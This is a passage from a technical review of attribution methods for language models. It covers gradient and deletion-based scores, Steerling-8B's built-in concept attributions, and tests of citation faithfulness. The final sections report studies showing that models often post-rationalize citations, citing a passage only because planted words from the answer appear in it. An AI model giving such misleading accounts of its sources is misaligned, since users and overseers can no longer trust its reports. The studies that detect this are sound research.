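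To see how much these choices matter, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset. Answers were at most 16 tokens long. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own words got 29% of it (counting positive and negative scores alike), the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the token that marks the start of the text, which carries no content.

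Nguyen then kept the model's own words fixed and scored only the prompt tokens. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and the two top-five lists shared just over half their tokens on average.

Changing the score had a similar effect, even though the output token stayed the same. Rankings based on the logit had a correlation of 0.57 with those based on the log-probability and 0.62 with those based on the probability. The correlation between log-probability and probability rankings was 0.47. The reason is clearest from the formula for the log-probability of token y:

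log p_y = ℓ_y − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

The second term covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the word "French" in the prompt raises the logits of "noir", "brun" and "blanc" by the same amount. "French" gets credit for raising the logit of "noir". If those three words are the only serious candidates, though, it gets almost no credit for the log-probability of "noir", because the other two logits rose just as much.

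The 29% figure may not hold for longer answers or other methods. Integrated Gradients also had large numerical errors on this model, which may explain some of the disagreement between rankings.

### Following influence through the model's own words

Keeping the model's earlier words fixed hides any influence that passed through them. This matters most when a model reasons in steps. Suppose the prompt is "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 apples. She eats 2. How many are left?" The model writes "She starts with 12 apples" and then "12 − 2 leaves 10". The sentence about boxes led to the number 12, but the model could read that number from its own first line when it wrote the second line.

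Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, present a method called CAGE that traces this indirect influence:

1. Use any attribution method to score each generated sentence against every earlier sentence, including generated ones.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.
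3. Multiply the scores along every path from the output back to the prompt, and add up the results.

In the apple problem, suppose all the credit for the model's first line goes to the sentence about boxes. Credit for the second line goes 60% to the first line, 30% to "She eats 2" and 10% directly to the sentence about boxes. A method that discards credit to the model's own words rescales the remaining 30% and 10% to 75% for "She eats 2" and 25% for the sentence about boxes. CAGE passes the first line's 60% back to the sentence about boxes, which gets 10% + 60% × 100% = 70%, and "She eats 2" gets 30%.

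If A is the table of direct scores, the table of total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A holds the direct influences, A² those with one sentence in between, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

The 70% does not predict what happens if someone deletes the sentence about boxes. If "She starts with 12 apples" stays in place, the model can still subtract 2 from 12. The deletion would affect the answer only if the model rewrote its reasoning from the start.

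Because the rescaling in step 2 makes the scores add up to 1, CAGE divides full credit among the prompt sentences even when the answer came mostly from the model's weights. Setting negative scores to zero also hides the effect of any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz tried dropping both rules, but the scores then grew out of control along the paths and did worse in deletion tests.

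CAGE was tested on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of five attribution methods, it was compared with a version that discards credit to the model's own words. The tasks were arithmetic word problems (Math), questions that require several facts (MorehopQA) and requests to repeat some of the facts in a list (Facts).

| Test | Comparisons CAGE won | Average gain | Largest gain |
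|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Math | 17 of 20 | 40% | 134% |
| Deletion, Math | 40 of 40 | 16% | 37% |
| Deletion, MorehopQA and Facts, 8B models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 30% |
| Deletion, MorehopQA and Facts, smaller models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 28% |

For the coverage test, Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to the word problems and counted how many of the sentences needed to solve each problem received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. This test rewards spreading credit evenly over the needed sentences, however much each one influenced the model, but their abstract presents the 40% gain as an improvement in faithfulness. The deletion tests are better evidence of faithfulness, and the average gains on those were 11% to 16%.

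*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that scores how much each step of a model's reasoning is influenced by everything before it. AttriCoT deletes one sentence or step at a time and measures how the probabilities of all the later steps change, so one run per deletion is enough to compute all the scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did up to 15–30% better in deletion-style tests than Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences.

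The same problem occurs in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depends on a health reason the customer gave earlier and on an insurance record the assistant had looked up. Ordinary attribution gives its highest score to the latest message, which confirms the cancellation but does not mention insurance. Its method, also called Tokengeist, applies attribution again to each message it finds until it reaches messages from outside the model. Across four models, this raised the share of true sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

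Language models listed the true sources, and humans checked a sample. GPT-4.1 generated some of the conversations, while a different model computed the scores. The results therefore show that Tokengeist can find the messages where information entered a conversation, but not that deleting those messages would have changed what GPT-4.1 wrote.

### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test removes parts of the input in order of their scores, highest first, and measures the probability of the original output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly. Suppose it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under one ranking, and from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 under another. The averages are 0.375 and 0.625, so the first ranking is better. The insertion test starts with those parts blank and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise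 quickly.

According to Nguyen, a test of attribution scores has to match the question the scores were meant to answer. It should remove only the parts that could receive credit, keep the fixed parts in place and measure the same score. It should also reuse the original output, because letting the model write a new answer would test something else.

When Nguyen tested the OLMoE scores this way, the scores ranked tokens better than random orderings did for 91% of output tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. But a random ordering is a weak baseline. Both tests also use only the order of the scores, so they cannot show whether an attribution predicts the size of a change.

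Some tests do use the sizes of the scores, keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this favours methods whose scores are high on average, because those methods keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132 on a test of whether the kept words alone preserve the output. Integrated Gradients kept about 18 words and got 0.089. When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same number of words, random scores had the lowest average on this test for both models they studied. Even then, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words.

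### Ablated text is unlike training text

Deleting part of an input may change a model's output because the deletion removed information, or because the model wasn't trained on inputs damaged in that way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested both effects on images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly fell to 0.5% when they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. Networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input, since the remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of the images.

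Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each round of deletions, a test known as ROAR (remove and retrain). This would take a great deal of compute for a large language model, and the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that ROAR also favours blurry attributions.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection differently. For a given trained model, they argue, the deletion really did cause the change in output. But the response to an unfamiliar input depends partly on accidents such as the model's random starting weights, and readers expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned. They propose also training the model on inputs with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy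 by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six text classification tasks.

By the standard of Madsen and colleagues, which requires such training, deletion-based scores for ordinary models are not faithful.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual the altered text is for a language model. They changed 10% to 50% of the tokens in sentences from film reviews, and counted an altered sentence as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, one trained to follow general instructions and one trained only to classify reviews.

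| What happened to the tokens | Abnormal to the general model | Abnormal to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Replaced with a "mask" or "unknown" token | 93–100% | 0–2% |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 63–81% | about 0% |
| Rewritten fluently by another model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

For the general model, the choice of replacement also changed which attribution methods looked most faithful. The methods' rankings agreed closely when three different models rewrote the text, but correlated weakly under the other replacements.

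Deleting a whole passage from a long prompt usually leaves grammatical text, so it is probably a milder change than deleting words from a short sentence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not test this. The objection applies more strongly to CAGE's deletion tests, because Walker and Ewetz replaced each deleted sentence with end-of-text tokens.

### Scores that add up can still mislead

Scores from Integrated Gradients and Shapley values add up to the whole change in output, a property called completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this property can make scores useless for predicting what a model does when its input changes slightly.

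Suppose two models each have a single input feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 − 0 = 1 in both. But one model's output may rise steadily from 0 to 1, while the other's climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Raising the feature slightly above 1 then increases the first model's output and, if the fall continues, decreases the second's. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the real input.

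The theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each score depends only on that feature's function. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its real value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
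- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the real input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Suppose a user looks only at the scores and must decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Let a be the lowest probability, over all the models whose output rises, that the user decides correctly, and let b be the same for models whose output falls. The theorem states that

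a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. This is a worst-case result, and a method could still do well on the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but they did not test language models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case, while plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

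The theorem does not directly cover deleting passages, because a passage is either present or absent and cannot vary continuously. But Shapley values for passages fail in a similar way. They were the same in the Moon example, where either passage was enough, and in the Alice and Charlie example, where the answer needed both. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out scores, because they are not complete.

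Completeness is also a poor test of quality because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, methods designed to satisfy it pass automatically. Integrated Gradients is one such method, but in practice it failed the test on OLMoE. This model sends each token through a few of its many internal blocks, called experts. The selection can change abruptly as the method moves from the baseline to the real input, and gradients miss those changes. With 200 points along the path, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference in output was 47% of that difference. It fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the selection of experts fixed.

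Yet these same scores usually beat random orderings in the deletion and insertion tests. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with their margin over random orderings (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion), so it is not a good reason to trust or reject a ranking.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on inputs changed to test it. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, testing whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs to succeed more than 90% of the time, even if the output can't change faster than the input. Testing the effect of deleting one known passage takes only one extra run.

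## How can attribution be built into a model?

Blanking out part of a prompt and measuring the effect works only if the model responds sensibly to the blank. Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, tries to ensure this by putting blanks into the training text. In their August 2026 report, Madsen and colleagues generalize the idea, saying that developers should decide which attributions people will want, then design the data, the model and its training so that those attributions are faithful. Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, traces each stretch of its output to tokens in the prompt, to human-readable concepts and to similar text in its training data.

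### The case against explaining a finished model

Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. According to Madsen and colleagues, this does not train the model to develop the structure that later explanations depend on. For example, the model isn't trained to respond sensibly to a missing input, because ordinary text never has a row of zeros where the word "Moon" should be.

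They find similar gaps in other tools for explaining trained models:

- A probe is a small classifier that detects a topic from the model's hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the hidden state into a long list of features. Different random starting points produce different lists. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whom the report cites, found that random autoencoders matched trained ones on some standard tests.
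- A model's written reasoning can sound right even if the answer came about in another way.

Another argument is that two equally accurate models can work differently inside, so that an input counts in favour of an answer in one model and against it in the other. A faithful explanation of one model may therefore be of little use for understanding its retrained replacement. To address this, Guide Labs fixes the list of concepts, the meaning of "absent" and the attribution formulas before training. This makes explanations from different training runs comparable, but two runs could still credit different passages for the same answer.

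The argument about missing inputs is strongest for single words, because removing a whole search result still leaves an ordinary prompt. Madsen and colleagues also accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in a given case, but they object that nothing in ordinary training guarantees they will.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of attribution, if its training produces five properties:

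1. **Nativeness:** the variables that receive credit take part in computing the output.
2. **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it, to within the tolerance ξ.
3. **Validity:** training prepared the model for changes of that kind.
4. **Interpretation:** the human description of each variable accurately states what the variable encodes.
5. **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a chosen share ζ of the prediction, and the method reports the remainder.

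Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect, while interpretation and coverage concern what a person can learn from the result. An attribution can do well on one group and badly on the other. For example, if a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the attribution may predict exactly what happens when an operator weakens the variable, yet the label would mislead the operator about why.

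A model can meet the conditions for one kind of attribution but not another, so Steerling's concept scores and prompt scores need separate evidence.

### Training on blanks

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. In training, a program hides part of a text and the model fills it in:

1. Draw a masking rate t between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a special mask token with probability t.
3. Have the model predict the hidden tokens from the rest of the text, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors.

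If M is the set of masked positions and x_t the masked text, the training loss is the average of

(1 / |M|) × Σ_{i in M} −log p(xᵢ | x_t)

over many texts and masking rates.

To generate text in the benchmark tests, the model starts with a block of 64 masks. At each step, the program reveals the token that the model predicts with the most confidence. When the block is full, the model starts the next one. When predicting a token, the model can use everything in that token's block and in earlier blocks.

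Madsen and colleagues argue that the model learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position" because masks appear throughout training. To preserve this when they trained Steerling to follow instructions, they masked the user's messages as well as the answers. LLaDA, the earlier diffusion model whose recipe they adapted, masks only the answers at that stage.

This does train the model on conversations with a single masked token. When t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, every number of masked tokens from none to all is equally likely too, so a 500-token conversation has exactly one masked token in about one of every 500 draws.

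Blanking a whole passage is less like the masking used in training. The instruction stage used one masking rate for the entire conversation, so it almost never blanked a whole passage and left the rest of the prompt intact. Pretraining came closer to this because it drew a separate rate for each block of 64 tokens.

A mask also hides a word while still showing that one was there. In "The Moon is … kilometres across", the model can predict the missing figure from its weights, so masking the figure measures what the figure adds beyond that prediction.

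Heavy masking can damage a model. During pretraining, Guide Labs gradually raised the typical masking rate from 20% to 80%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter, to 29.8% at the end of pretraining. Guide Labs later continued training from that point in two ways. Training on ten billion more tokens with uniformly drawn masking rates raised the score to 41.6%, while the same amount of training with heavy masking lowered it to 28.0%.

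### Scoring the prompt

Madsen and colleagues define the importance of prompt token i as the drop in the output token's logit when a mask replaces token i:

αᵢ = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x with token i masked)

Steerling computes something else. It uses Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. If Tᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, T_mask the list for the mask, and S the number of points on the path between them, the score is

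φᵢ = (1/S) × Σₛ (Tᵢ − T_mask) · ∇ℓ_y, with the gradient taken at T_mask + (s/S)(Tᵢ − T_mask)

As in any use of Integrated Gradients, the points between the two ends of this path are blends of them, while in training every position held either a real token or a mask. Madsen and colleagues' claim that the path stays within what the model was trained on is therefore true only of the ends. Nguyen, who also worked on the Steerling report, acknowledges elsewhere that such paths cross points that match no real token.

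The blends can affect φᵢ only if the other tokens move too. If only token i moves, the integral equals the difference in the model's output between the two ends, so φᵢ equals αᵢ, which can be computed without gradients by running the model once with the token and once without it.

In the usual form of Integrated Gradients, all the tokens move from the baseline to the actual input together. The total of the scores depends only on the model's outputs at those two ends, but how it is divided among the tokens depends on the model's behaviour on the blends in between. This is why the two passages stating the Moon's diameter each got credit, although removing either one changes nothing. The formula in the report doesn't show which version Steerling uses.

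Agreement is the condition that matters most for someone about to edit a prompt, but the report includes no measurement of it for prompt tokens, because all four of its interpretability metrics concern concepts. Madsen and colleagues present masked training as enough to make a model inherently interpretable for inputs, but their reasoning establishes only validity.

The definition of αᵢ cannot establish agreement, because agreement requires a prediction made before running the changed input, and αᵢ comes from running it. A test of agreement would check whether the Integrated Gradients scores match the effects of masking single tokens, or whether single-token scores predict the effect of masking several tokens at once.

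Masked training lets such tests run with little compute. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) therefore searches for the explanations that score best on measured faithfulness, instead of relying on a formula. Guide Labs' report cites earlier work that added masking by fine-tuning an existing model, so meeting the validity condition doesn't always require training a new one. Madsen and colleagues prefer to start masking during pretraining, while the model's internal representations are still forming, and say that fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees.

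The only figures for Integrated Gradients on Steerling-8B come from Nguyen, who measured how far the scores were from adding up to the whole change in the logit. The table gives the gap as a percentage of that change:

| Points on the path | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 128% |
| 8 | 88% | 72% |
| 32 | 47% | 74% |
| 128 | 26% | 27% |
| 256 | 18% | 21% |
| 512 | not run | 24% |
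| 1,024 | not run | 15% |
| 2,048 | not run | 13% |

If the logit changes by 10, a gap of 18% means the sum of the scores differs from that change by 1.8. The gap mostly shrinks as the number of points grows, which suggests much of it is numerical error. Getting it down to 13% took 2,048 forward and backward passes, and the gap was still falling.

These measurements used a baseline of all zeros, a kind of blank input that Guide Labs rejects because the model hasn't been trained on it, so they don't show how well the scores add up when the path starts from the mask. Even a smaller gap would not establish agreement, since scores that add up can still be misleading.

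### An additive layer of concepts

The design differs most from an ordinary model in its use of concepts. Guide Labs built its own library of concepts, Atlas, because it found existing lists unsuitable. Some contained only single words, some covered too narrow a subject, and others came from patterns inside models that might mean nothing to a person. A language model tagged 44 million short chunks of text with topics, styles and purposes, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. A program grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, leaving more than 33,000 concepts. A classifier then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the pretraining text.

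Steerling's concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that produces logits. It splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts. The second, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual, ε, is what remains after these two sums. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

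Because a logit is the product of h with a stored vector W_y, it splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 2) and the vector for the token "kilometres" is (2, 1). The logit is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and it might divide as follows:

| Part | Strength × vector | Contribution to "kilometres" |
|---|---|---|
| "Units of length" | 0.9 × (2, 1) | 4.5 |
| "The Moon" | 0.8 × (1, 0) | 1.6 |
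| An unnamed concept | 0.5 × (0, 2) | 1.0 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

Halving the strength of "units of length" should lower the logit by 2.25, to 5.75. The prediction is exact if the residual keeps its old value. If the program recomputes the residual after the edit, the residual offsets the change and the logit stays at 8.

The split is also exact, but only because the residual is defined as the remainder. If we replace "the Moon" with an irrelevant concept such as "cheese-making", with a strength of 0.5 and the vector (1, −3), its contribution is −0.5, the residual's rises to 3.0, and the total is still 8. Evidence that the concepts are the right ones therefore has to come from coverage and interpretation, not from the exact sum.

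Guide Labs trains the layer with several extra objectives to make the concepts meaningful. The labels record only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the model combines its estimates for the individual tokens:

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

For three tokens with estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. Training pushes the result towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it does not. A second objective trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out, and a third penalises overlap in the information the two groups carry. Training also drops the residual at random to keep the model from relying on it too much.

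Madsen and colleagues report four metrics after pretraining, after a shorter second phase of training on a different mix of text, and after instruction training.

| Metric | Pretraining | Second phase | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
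| Known concept alignment, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept contribution measures coverage. It adds up the sizes of the contributions from named and unnamed concepts, then divides by the total including the residual. In the example above, this gives 7.1 / 8.0, or 0.89. Named concepts alone give 6.1 / 8.0, or 0.76. Steerling's figures also combine named and unnamed concepts, so they overstate how much of a prediction the named concepts explain.

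The evidence on how much the residual matters is mixed. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model's release, reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in a smaller experiment, training a model without a residual lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense text completion, from about 36% to 31%. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual for that reason.

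Concept loss measures how well the model predicts the labels, averaged over every concept. Almost all concepts are absent from any given chunk, so even a poor predictor has a low average loss. In one of Guide Labs' checks, its classifier assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would also have a loss of about 0.002. A better sign is the 96.2% that Guide Labs reports for detecting named concepts in new text. This is the chance that a chunk with a concept scores higher for that concept than a chunk without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

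The independence loss rose by 85% during instruction training, so named and unnamed concepts overlapped more in the version meant for users. When two parts carry the same information, any division of credit between them is partly arbitrary. Madsen and colleagues describe this independence as a requirement for concept attribution.

The alignment score is a language model's rating of how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes most strongly. A score of 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept, and a 4 means that they mostly do, with minor noise.

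Nine annotators also judged the library by looking at lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They rated 55% of the lists as a recognisable concept, 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, annotators gave Atlas's names an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is evidence that Atlas's names summarise text well, but it doesn't test what the matching variables encode inside Steerling.

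Most of the model's computation happens before the concept layer, so the layer can show that "units of length" raised the logit of "kilometres", but not what in the prompt activated "units of length". *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) traces this earlier step by applying Integrated Gradients to the strength of a concept instead of to a logit. This connects the prompt to the concept and the concept to the output, but the accuracy of the prompt-to-concept link, like that of the prompt scores, has not been tested.

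### Finding similar training text

Steerling's third kind of attribution looks for text in the training data that resembles the output. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the output into chunks.
2. Average the model's internal state over each chunk, which gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Use a small separate network to convert this into a list of 1,024 numbers.
4. Search an index of about 11 billion training chunks for the closest matches.

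Madsen and colleagues state that the search results show similarity, not cause. If Steerling gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, for example, the search may return an encyclopedia article with that figure even though the model learned it from other pages. Finding the cause would mean estimating how the model would differ if it had been trained without a given chunk, which they consider impractical at this scale.

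Guide Labs' public posts go further than the report and describe attribution in terms the method does not support. In February 2026, Guide Labs wrote of training data that "drove the output", and its *Alignment Without Retraining* promises to trace outputs to the documents that "shaped" them.

Even as a measure of similarity, the search does not meet the report's standard. Madsen and colleagues say similarity is meaningful if it reflects the model's own representations, which is certain when the same network produces both the prediction and the index. But a different model produced Steerling's index, so the small network in step 3 has to translate between the two models.

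In the report's accuracy test, the developers used 1,000 chunks from the index as queries, and the search placed the original chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the index works as a search engine, but it does not test the translation or show that the search finds the right matches for text Steerling has written.

### What the design costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. The number of concepts stays fixed as the model grows, so the layer's share shrinks from about 89% for a network of 10 million parameters to under 1% for the largest models. These figures exclude the labelling of 11 billion chunks of text before training.

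To test whether the layer weakens the model, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models with and without it. For each of several computing budgets, they trained models of different sizes and recorded the lowest loss. They conclude that the layer weakens the model by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. Ismail and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier design without a residual, calling the effect a "fixed tax".

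A curve fitted to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The same approach predicted a concept contribution of 0.915, and the actual value was 0.876 after the second phase of training. Both predictions are fairly close, given that Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of the small concept models. The report describes the runs as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists for the small concept models differ by a factor of only about 31.

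A good forecast of Steerling's loss also doesn't reveal what the concept layer cost. Measuring that at full size would take an 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept layer, and the report does not include one. It compares Steerling with other companies' models instead, each of which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Base version, 7 benchmarks | Instruction-trained version, 6 benchmarks |
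|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the Steerling base model as within about 10% of its peers on average. The peers in the table average 57.8, and Steerling is about 11% lower. The instruction-trained version, which is closer to what an ordinary user would want, is about 26% below its peers' average of 45.4. It scored 10.4% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 26.6% for LLaDA, another diffusion model.

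Steerling's smaller computing budget may explain much of the difference. The developers also found that their pretraining text contained too little mathematics and code. The comparison therefore suggests that a model with this design can perform like ordinary open models from 2023, but it doesn't establish how much, if at all, the design itself lowers performance.

### Useful without a full account

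Anthropic's interpretability team takes a different approach to existing models. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving practical, and they are the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on its products. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

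Guide Labs does not promise a complete account of a model either, since its five conditions cover only chosen kinds of attribution. The disagreement is about whether the model must be trained to support a tool before the tool can be trusted, or whether testing the tool is enough. The answer may depend on how the tool is used. A monitor is useful if it catches problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, even if some of its readings are wrong, but someone about to delete a passage needs an accurate prediction for that passage.

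Post-hoc methods currently have better evidence for their predictions about the prompt. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of random deletions well, and the Steerling report gives no comparable figure. Guide Labs could object that nobody had trained the models in those tests to handle deletions. Running the same test on Steerling-8B, with masks in place of the deleted text, would answer that objection.

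## Do models cite the sources they used, and can they be taught to?

Most assistants cite a source by writing a marker such as [1] after a sentence, using the same next-token process that produced the sentence. This requires no deletions, gradients or special architecture. Readers tend to take the marker as a record of where the sentence came from, but evaluations usually check only whether the cited passage supports the sentence, not whether the model used it.

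### The planting test

To detect post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues started from the premise that if irrelevant text is added to the context and the answer stays the same, faithful citations should stay the same too. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document says that it is Berlin, and another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that took its answer from the first document should not cite the second, but one that answered from its weights and then searched the documents for "Berlin" might cite either.

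The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a question and five passages, and record its answer and citations.
2. Copy a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens, to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. Run the model again with the altered passage in the context.
4. Check whether the new answer cites the altered passage for the same phrase.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, on questions from Natural Questions with passages from Wikipedia. They added a phrase from the model's answer to a passage it had not cited for that phrase, then had the model answer again. Typical phrases were "Emperor penguin" and "The Choice", which state no fact by themselves. The new answer repeated the phrase in 63–70% of runs. In those runs, the model cited the altered passage 12% of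 the time when it was a random passage, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The highest figure, 57%, is how often a planted phrase led to a citation in one variant. The paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that are unfaithful, but it doesn't measure that share among ordinary citations. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited both the altered passage and the original.

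### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so citing a new passage for a sentence meant dropping the old one. From each sentence they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters. They found the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original sentence and checked its citation.

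In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the context.

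Their main addition is a control. A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract that rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For passages that the search returned but the model did not cite, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and because the model always picked its most likely next token, it would write its original answer again, without citing the passage. For passages taken from a different question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate. The model cited such a passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

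The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the base model cited these passages somewhere in the new answer in 79–90% of cases. That rate overstates post-rationalization, because Khan and Bhuyan chose only passages that the model had cited before planting. When they counted only the citation on the matching sentence, the attributable rate was 11–20%.

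The table shows attributable rates (%) for passages that the search returned but the model did not cite. The last three columns are for models that other developers made by further training the same base model.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
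| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (questions about web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's result as about one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven on QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower. RAGTruth has web passages and longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which of these differences explains the drop. A model's citation rate on one dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict its rate on others.

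These rates are also far below the 57% for Command R+. The two studies used different models, phrases and citation formats. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase, which can explain only part of the gap. In Khan and Bhuyan's study, the chosen words appeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing was planted. If planting did not change that share, counting only answers that contained the words would raise the rate on Natural Questions from 14% to at most about 23%.

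### Training for correct answers

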